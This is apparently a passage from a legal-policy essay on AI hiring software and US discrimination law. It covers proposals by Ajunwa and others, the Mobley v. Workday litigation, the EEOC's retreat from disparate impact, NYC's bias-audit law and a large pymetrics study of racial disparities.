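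They could also lead to different remedies. Since 1991, plaintiffs who prove intentional discrimination under Title VII have been able to seek compensatory and punitive damages, up to a combined $300,000 each from the largest employers. Plaintiffs who prove only disparate impact can't seek these damages, so evidence of intent could be worth much more to an applicant than a shifted burden of proof.

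### Recklessness and negligence

Bornstein's theory of reckless discrimination stays closer to existing law. She treats ignoring a known risk of bias as a form of intent, so that it counts as disparate treatment. Her theory would fit an employer that saw an audit showing bias and kept using the software. It would do little against an employer that never checked for bias and had no particular reason to suspect it.

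David Oppenheimer's *Negligent Discrimination* (1993) covers that employer as well. He argues that employers should be liable for failing to prevent discrimination that they know about or should expect. They would also be negligent if they made decisions with discriminatory effects without first examining their procedures, looking for less discriminatory alternatives and checking their own motives for stereotypes. Ajunwa draws on Oppenheimer, and her failure-to-audit version is close to his theory applied to software. But she would infer intent from the failure to audit, while he thinks carelessness should be enough for liability.

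Oppenheimer's negligence theory seems to best fit what usually goes wrong. An employer is careless if it buys a ranking tool and never checks it, but it is a stretch to call that intent. Title VII has no general claim for negligence in hiring, though, so his theory would also need new law.

### Could a court adopt it?

The following objections are an analysis of the statute and the case law, not a summary of published criticism.

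Title VII allows a disparate impact claim to succeed "only if" the plaintiff demonstrates that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, or meets the statute's terms for proposing an alternative. The statute defines "demonstrates" to include meeting the burden of persuasion, so a court that moved this burden to the employer would contradict Congress. *Griggs* is a poor precedent for moving it because the Supreme Court decided that case twenty years before Congress wrote those words.

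Courts have more freedom over how plaintiffs prove intent. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court created a procedure that requires an employer to explain why it rejected a plaintiff who has presented initial evidence of discrimination. But later decisions left the final burden of proof with the plaintiff. The Court has also become stricter about rules that judges add to Title VII. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it unanimously struck down a requirement that some courts had imposed only on plaintiffs from majority groups, because Title VII's text didn't contain it. Judges could object to an extra burden on employers for the same reason.

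The comparison with negligence per se also has a gap. The driver broke a traffic law, but Title VII doesn't require anyone to audit software, so an employer that skips an audit has broken no rule. Congress could require audits, but the EEOC can't do so through a binding Title VII regulation. As the agency notes in its regulatory plan, its power to make such rules extends only to procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

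Title VII's text gives some support to Ajunwa's reliance on potential harm, since it forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities. But almost every hiring criterion correlates with some protected trait, so if potential harm were enough, nearly all of them could be challenged in court. Federal courts also award damages only to plaintiffs who have suffered an actual injury, so an applicant whom the software ranked first could not sue over its potential to harm someone else.

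A more modest version of the proposal could survive these objections. Judges could let a jury treat an unexplained failure to audit as one piece of evidence of intent, while leaving the burden of proof with the plaintiff. That would help only applicants who had other evidence.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of the existing law is Derek Mobley's 2023 suit against the software vendor Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that nobody had read the application. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he alleges disparate impact by race, age and disability, and argues that Workday is liable as an agent of the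 employers that use it.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* at the pleading stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Federal antidiscrimination law counts an employer's agent as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated to Workday the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant to discriminate. Ajunwa had wanted vendors to share liability, and the ruling offers a way to do that without a new fiduciary duty.

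On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the suit. She found that Mobley had alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied in the U.S. District Court order that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason for not telling them about the suit.

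Workday then argued that the age law's disparate impact rule doesn't protect job applicants. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but Lin rejected it in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from the state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether the age law's rule covers applicants, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* page.

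The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people, that the discovery data don't include age, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

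The case has so far removed some obstacles but not others. Mobley doesn't have to prove intent for his remaining federal claims. Lin also lifted some of the secrecy by ordering Workday to identify customers that used its AI hiring technology, a dispute that People Matters covered. But access to a company's data helps little if the data don't record the trait at issue.

The requirement to name a particular practice is also at issue again. In 2025, Lin accepted "Workday's AI recommendation system" as a single policy. Workday now describes three separate features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer turns on and configures for itself. If Lin agrees that these differences matter, applicants may have to sue each employer separately.

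Workday's most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants are rejected or hear nothing almost everywhere they apply. A better test would compare the gap in selection rates between groups at employers that had enabled the features with the gap at employers that had not. If the gap were no larger where the features were on, Workday would have a strong defense.

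The case has not reached the question of business necessity. A win on the age claim would not settle that question for Title VII, because the age discrimination law lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 but now opposes disparate impact, the theory underlying his claim. It removed its guidance on AI and hiring from its website in January 2025. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. According to the order, the doctrine treats unequal outcomes as presumptive discrimination and pushes employers to consider race. The EEOC then halted its investigations of disparate impact claims. The law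 firm Jackson Lewis links this and several other steps to the June 2026 opinion that EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas had requested from the Office of Legal Counsel.

The EEOC's new enforcement plan gives priority to disparate treatment, and the agency is also trying to stop collecting much of the data that disparate impact cases depend on. Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the commissioners voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. They argued that the data were unnecessary for enforcement and that the burden outweighed the benefits. Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records. That decision affects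 people like the former prisoners whose experiences led Ajunwa to study hiring software.

The Uniform Guidelines still stand, with no final rescission reported by early December 2026. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) explains that the agency has split the work into two rulemakings. One would rescind the interpretive rules, including the validation standards, and the other would end the recordkeeping requirements. The second could matter more for software cases, because nobody can calculate the four-fifths ratio if the employer kept no data.

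Burrows rejects the administration's argument that disparate impact doctrine pushes employers to decide by race. She replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects people of every race. She says the administration is wrong to rely on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a Supreme Court case about intentional, race-based redistricting. She also thinks the doctrine gives employers a reason to check that AI tools work as advertised.

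Burrows has the better reading of the statute, but she dismisses the incentive problem too quickly, because proving that a requirement is job-related costs money. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, which limits how they can reduce disparities in hiring. An employer that finds a disparity in its software can still remove an irrelevant criterion for everyone.

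## Mandatory audits: the 2021 proposal and how audits have worked since

Employers can't correct a disparity until they find it, and no federal law requires them to look for one. In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, Ajunwa argues that they should be required to. She writes that employers owe applicants a duty of care, and that an employer that uses hiring software fulfills that duty partly by auditing the software regularly.

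She takes the idea of the duty from other legal scholars. Richard Thompson Ford thinks antidiscrimination law already obliges employers to avoid decisions that undermine social equality, although nobody has defined the obligation well. Noah Zatz discusses *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005), in which a federal appeals court held that a hospital could be liable for sexual harassment by a doctor it didn't employ. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the hospital would be just as responsible if a patient's pet macaw bit women but not men and the hospital did nothing.

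The macaw is a good comparison for hiring software, which also has no motive. But everyone on the ward would know about the macaw, whereas an employer may not know that its software rejects too many women. The duty Ajunwa proposes therefore goes further than the one in *Dunn*, because it requires employers to find out whether their software discriminates.

### What an audit needs

Ajunwa would require large employers to check their own hiring results for disparate impact. They would also have to check whether the software's predictions hold up for real applicants, since those predictions can rest on coincidences in the training data. She bases the proposal on banking, where internal auditors work independently of daily operations and ideally report to a committee of outside directors. She thinks audits would also benefit employers, who might learn that people they rejected went on to excel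 elsewhere.

These audits depend on records. Federal rules already require employers to keep submitted applications for a year, but an application that someone couldn't finish may leave no record. In *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, given to the EEOC in January 2023, she said that she and Greene had tried to apply for a part-time job at a major retailer, but the form wouldn't let them submit it unless they promised unlimited availability. She wants the law to allow only hiring systems that retain failed and unfinished applications. She criticized the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress that was otherwise close to her plan, for lacking this requirement.

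Auditors also need applicants' race, sex and age, which employers usually avoid asking about or leave optional. Ajunwa proposes an electronic version of the "tear-off sheet" from paper applications, which a clerk removed before passing the rest to the person hiring. Every applicant would have to answer the demographic questions, and the system would hide the answers from decision-makers until they had made their choice. The EEOC said in an informal letter in 2002 that tear-off sheets were lawful.

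The tear-off sheet would fix a problem seen in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the vendor says the discovery data don't include age. But the sheet would have to come first on the form, or the statistics would still leave out people who gave up halfway.

The obvious objection is privacy. Ajunwa would require employers to delete the data after a fixed period and pay steep penalties if they resell it. She also says that anonymizing and aggregating the data "easily" resolves the tension between keeping records for audits and letting applicants control their information. Totals are enough to calculate a four-fifths ratio, but an auditor checking whether the same people keep getting rejected needs records linked by person.

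Employers will also object to the cost. Ajunwa answers that they already have a duty not to discriminate, and that self-audits should add no economic burden if the software stores the right data. The second claim is plausible for calculating selection rates, but not for hiring outside auditors or conducting validation studies.

An audit that finds bias also gives plaintiffs evidence, which Ajunwa treats as a benefit because she wants audits to make lawsuits easier. For the same reason, a cautious company lawyer might advise against auditing. Other scholars have considered a safe harbor, which would protect employers that audit from some liability. Ajunwa leaves that question to them, but a safe harbor matters less under her plan than under a voluntary one because employers couldn't refuse the audit.

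### Can an employer fix what it finds?

If an audit shows that software rejects too many Black applicants, an employer that changes the software is acting because of race. Under *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters' case, that could be disparate treatment. Joshua Kroll and colleagues raised this concern in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017).

Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* is narrower, because those firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam. An employer that revises its software for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone. The *Ricci* majority said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Ajunwa builds on Kim's argument that the law allows audits by arguing that the spirit of the law requires them.

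Kim's reading seems right, and it gives employers fairly clear guidance in most cases. If the delivery company finds that its filter for gaps in work history rejects too many women, it can drop the filter for all future applicants. But if it has already told some men that they passed, canceling those results would look a lot like what New Haven did.

The law is less settled when a vendor uses race data while building a model, to make sure that groups pass at similar rates, and then scores each applicant without knowing their race. The Office of Legal Counsel's broad reading of *Ricci* makes this practice riskier.

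### Outside auditors and the Fair Automated Hiring Mark

Loren Larsen of HireVue has argued that companies should audit their own algorithms every day and not rely solely on an outside firm. Dipayan Ghosh, a former Facebook privacy official, has no confidence in internal reviews, because the public can't check them. Ajunwa would require both internal and external audits.

For external audits, Ajunwa proposes a Fair Automated Hiring Mark, which employers could display in job advertisements. Teams of lawyers and software engineers or data scientists would examine the hiring software periodically, and an employer would have to pass each audit to keep the mark. She compares the mark to LEED, the certification for environmentally friendly buildings.

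The EEOC could run the scheme, but Ajunwa worries about industry influence and changes of government. In 2017 the agency's acting chair, a Trump appointee, halted a rule that would have made employers report pay by race and sex. The agency's later retreat from disparate impact shows her worry was justified.

A private certifier has a different weakness: it earns its money from the companies it certifies. Ajunwa replies that the certifier would depend on applicants' trust, and that applicants could expose a worthless mark online. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her work, which explains why applicants can't tell how hiring software treated them. Credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and before 2008 they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

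Her own example shows how an audit can mislead even when no one lies. In January 2021, HireVue announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). The audit covered only pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, such as college students. It left out custom assessments, which HireVue designs around the results a particular client wants and which may predict how well a candidate would perform there. Custom assessments are the most likely to copy the bias in a client's existing workforce. ORCAA acknowledged that the use it audited was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business.

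Ajunwa still welcomed the audit, which HireVue had undertaken voluntarily and which identified accents and answer length as issues to investigate further. She concluded that audits need common standards and perhaps a government auditor. An audit of this kind should at least report how many people each product screened and the outcomes for each protected class.

Ajunwa took a firmer position in her 2023 testimony, telling the EEOC that internal audits were not enough and asking it to require external ones, conducted by the agency or by auditors it certified. She also asked it to build its own auditing software, to recognize discrimination per se, and to announce that the Uniform Guidelines covered the variables and record-keeping in hiring software. Most of this would have stretched the agency's limited rulemaking powers. Her request for better records was the most achievable, but the EEOC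 is now moving in the opposite direction.

### Unions and algorithmic blackballing

Ajunwa also wants unions to bargain over which data hiring software may use, what employers may do with the results, and whether an applicant's profile may be shared with other employers. Unions could also help analyze what a job involves, so that the hiring criteria measure ability to do it.

Ajunwa admits that unions normally bargain for people who already have jobs. The law is a bigger obstacle than she suggests. In *Star Tribune* (1989), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that applicants are not employees for bargaining purposes, so a newspaper didn't have to bargain over drug tests for them. Employers can refuse to bargain over hiring software on the same reasoning. Also, only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. Unions have a stronger position on software that decides promotions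 and transfers, because it affects their own members.

She wants unions to stop algorithmic blackballing, her term for repeated rejection caused by the reuse or sale of a stored profile. In her example, John applies to a large corporation through its hiring platform. The platform creates a profile of him, and the company rejects him. Years later he applies for a different job there, perhaps with a new credential or better communication skills, but the platform revives the old profile and he is rejected again. If the platform sells the profile, other employers may reject him for the same reason.

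Ajunwa wrote in 2021 that no law prohibited hiring platforms from selling applicants' data. California has since given applicants the right to tell larger businesses to delete their data or stop selling it, but this helps only people who know that a profile exists.

### New York City's experiment

New York City has tried a version of Ajunwa's plan. Local Law 144 of 2021 has been in force since 2023, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the nation. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers that use an automated employment decision tool must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

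Ajunwa had described an early draft of the law in her article. That draft would have banned the sale of unaudited tools, and the audits would have considered the city's whole list of protected traits, including age and disability. The final version puts the duty on employers, and the audits have to cover only sex, race and ethnicity. It also sets no passing score, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although someone could still sue the employer for discrimination.

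The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the effect in *Null Compliance* (2024), for which student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because an employer with no posted audit might not be using a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered.

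The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation, while the state's auditors found 17 at the same companies. A summary reposted by 100percentbronx (2025) says that the agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

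Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect a more aggressive agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has a larger budget and staff.

State rules rely more on records than on audits:

- **California** has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. It doesn't require audits, but evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case. This is close to the modest version of Ajunwa's 2020 proposal.
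- **Illinois** requires employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to meet in person to report the race and ethnicity of the people they advance, reject and hire. An employer can avoid this by having a person take part in the decision. Since January 2026 the state has also banned AI with discriminatory effects in hiring, without requiring an audit.

### What 4 million applications showed

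The best evidence on whether audits catch bias comes from records that the vendor pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 3.4 million applicants, who submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like the employees, which is a more sophisticated version of Unicru's "clone your best people". On average it recommends 58% of applicants, and the rest are unlikely to get any further.

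Pymetrics seemed to set a good example. It tried to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded had examined seven of the models and confirmed that it did so during training. In 2021 Ajunwa had suggested video games as a possible alternative to standardized tests, citing an argument that they would be less discriminatory.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they found no adverse impact either. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They did find adverse impact when they looked at each position separately, as the Uniform Guidelines direct. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

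| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The middle row shows shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes them as shares of applicants. The 11,513 missing recommendations are about 7% of all applications from Black candidates, so the models did not wrongly reject a quarter of them.

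An invented example shows how pooling can hide bias. Two jobs use software from the same vendor:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Job B | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 1.10 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a perfect ratio, but that does not help the 140 Black applicants who failed at job A. Local Law 144 allows this kind of calculation. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all the data. An employer could therefore comply with the law by posting an audit that provides little information about that employer's own jobs.

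Many jobs attract too few applicants for an audit of that position alone to be reliable. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race. About 60% of all applicants hadn't reported it, and Ajunwa's tear-off sheet would supply the missing data.

### Rejected everywhere

The study also tested whether the same people are repeatedly rejected when employers share a vendor. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, only about 3% would have failed at all four. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and the real figures were above it at every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them failed at all ten.

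The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the simulation restricted people to the kinds of jobs they might realistically apply for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers compared their results with the experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to large firms. Rejections in that experiment matched the independent baseline, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a sign that the clustering may be distinctive to a shared vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious candidates to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Some real applicants would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer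 judged them independently, and the study did not measure who would have done the job well.

The paper takes the phrase "algorithmically blackballed" from Ajunwa's 2021 article, which it cites, and acknowledges her feedback. But it applies the phrase to rejection by a shared vendor, which differs slightly from the problem she described. John's problem is old data, which can affect him even at a single company, whereas two employers using the same model could both reject someone based on a new application. Pymetrics combined the two problems, because it stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Deleting old profiles would help John, but two identical models would still give an applicant the same result.

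The evidence for the racial disparities is stronger than the evidence for the repeated rejections, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. An employer might show that its model was job-related, and many of the applicants lived outside the United States. The researchers also didn't see whom the employers hired. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the paper has no causal evidence. She guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she points out that someone near the poverty line may have learned to treat risk differently.

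Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.
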